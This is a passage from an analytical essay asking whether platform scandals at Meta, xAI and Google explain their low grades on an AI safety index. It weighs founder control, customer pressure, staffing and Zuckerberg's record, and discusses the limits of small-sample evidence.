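Every cell of the table has at least one company in it. A history of platform scandal is neither necessary nor sufficient for a poor grade. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral received poor grades without one, while Google has had platform scandals and avoided a poor grade. Google is only 0.01 points above the cut-off, so a slightly stricter one would give it a poor grade too, but Google would still score 0.69 points higher than Meta. The three platform owners average 1.33 and the five other companies 1.32.

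The grades are still consistent with a weaker claim, that scandal makes a poor grade more likely. Among the five American companies, the three platform owners average 1.33, while Anthropic and OpenAI average 2.47. This comparison is fairer in one way, because the five face similar laws and critics. But there are ten ways to choose two companies out of five, so the two without platforms would take the top two places one time in ten by chance. People who worried about advanced AI also founded both of those companies, which could explain their grades even if the scandals at Facebook and X had no effect.

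Google DeepMind complicates the comparison for the same reason. Its founders were already talking about the dangers of advanced AI when Google bought the laboratory in 2014. DeepMind's grade may reflect the founders' habits more than anything Google learned from YouTube.

### The rival explanations

Founder control cannot explain much of this pattern by itself. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, also hold a majority of their company's votes. Zuckerberg and Musk have similar power, but their companies' scores moved in opposite directions in 2026.

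Pressure from business customers could explain why Anthropic, OpenAI and Google ranked highest, since all three sell AI to large organisations, but Mistral also does and came last. Customers may care about reliability and where their data is stored without asking about catastrophic risks.

Sincere disagreement explains Zuckerberg's words better than it explains Meta's grades. Some people with no reason to help Meta share his view that AI should not be concentrated in a few hands. Masnick, who edits the blog Techdirt, wrote in August that Zuckerberg was right about decentralised AI but was the last person anyone should trust to deliver it. He pointed out that Fight for the Future, a campaign group that often criticises Meta, also saw centralisation as a danger. But disagreement doesn't explain why Meta scored twice as high as xAI, even though Musk repeats the warnings that Zuckerberg rejects.

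Staffing is the most plausible explanation for the difference between the two companies. Meta hired heavily from developers that already wrote detailed safety reports, while xAI had very few safety staff. But Zuckerberg and Musk decided how many people to hire and what work to give them, and staffing doesn't explain why they chose differently.

### Does Zuckerberg's record foretell his AI policy?

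In *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom*, Yank-Jacobs (2026) comes closer than anyone else in the press to arguing the inoculation hypothesis. He argues that Altman and Amodei spent the 2010s worrying in public about runaway AI while Zuckerberg was "turning up the dial on political extremism" and addicting teenagers to his apps. Now that Meta's models are among the best, he fears that Zuckerberg will force more careful rivals to choose between dropping their safeguards and falling behind.

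Yank-Jacobs's best evidence is how easily Zuckerberg has changed his principles. In January 2018 Zuckerberg promised to fix Facebook by dealing with abuse and foreign interference. In an October 2019 speech at Georgetown University, he warned against platforms deciding what people could say. He gave that speech more than a year before Facebook decided to apologise less, so his doubts about satisfying critics probably predate that decision. Yank-Jacobs sees the "checks and balances" of the August essay as another convenient principle, and notes that Meta is one of five companies that together own two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI.

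This argument is about Zuckerberg's character, which makes it different from inoculation. If he was always careless, he learned nothing from the scandals, and Meta would have the same AI policy even without the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Inoculation requires that the scandals made him less responsive. The moderators Facebook hired after 2016 are evidence that he once responded, though Yank-Jacobs could reply that he was only following the political mood. If so, the record gives little reason to expect today's AI policy to last either. The charge about extremism also goes further than the experiments on Facebook's feed can support.

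Musk fits this argument less well than Zuckerberg does. His record as a platform owner is at least as bad, yet Yank-Jacobs includes him among those who called for a slowdown. A platform's scandals evidently don't predict what its owner will say about AI. They might predict what the owner does, and xAI's F grade is consistent with that, but Meta's improving score is not.

### How little two companies can prove

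The resistance of both Meta and xAI to AI safety criticism is weak evidence that past scandals cause such resistance. If half of all developers resisted this criticism whatever their history, two chosen at random would both resist a quarter of the time. Meta and xAI were also not chosen at random, because they attracted attention partly by resisting. Both are American, have a dominant founder and have a great deal of money, and any of these might matter more than their scandals.

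The Index cannot settle the question even with nine companies, because its experts grade companies' practices, not their responses to requests. A careful company might respond worse to criticism than a careless one. A proper test would follow many similar requests to many developers and record how quickly each replied and what it changed.

It would also need more companies that own both advanced AI models and a platform with a history of scandals. ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, has faced years of criticism over privacy and children's safety, and it develops the widely used Doubao models. The Index has never included ByteDance.
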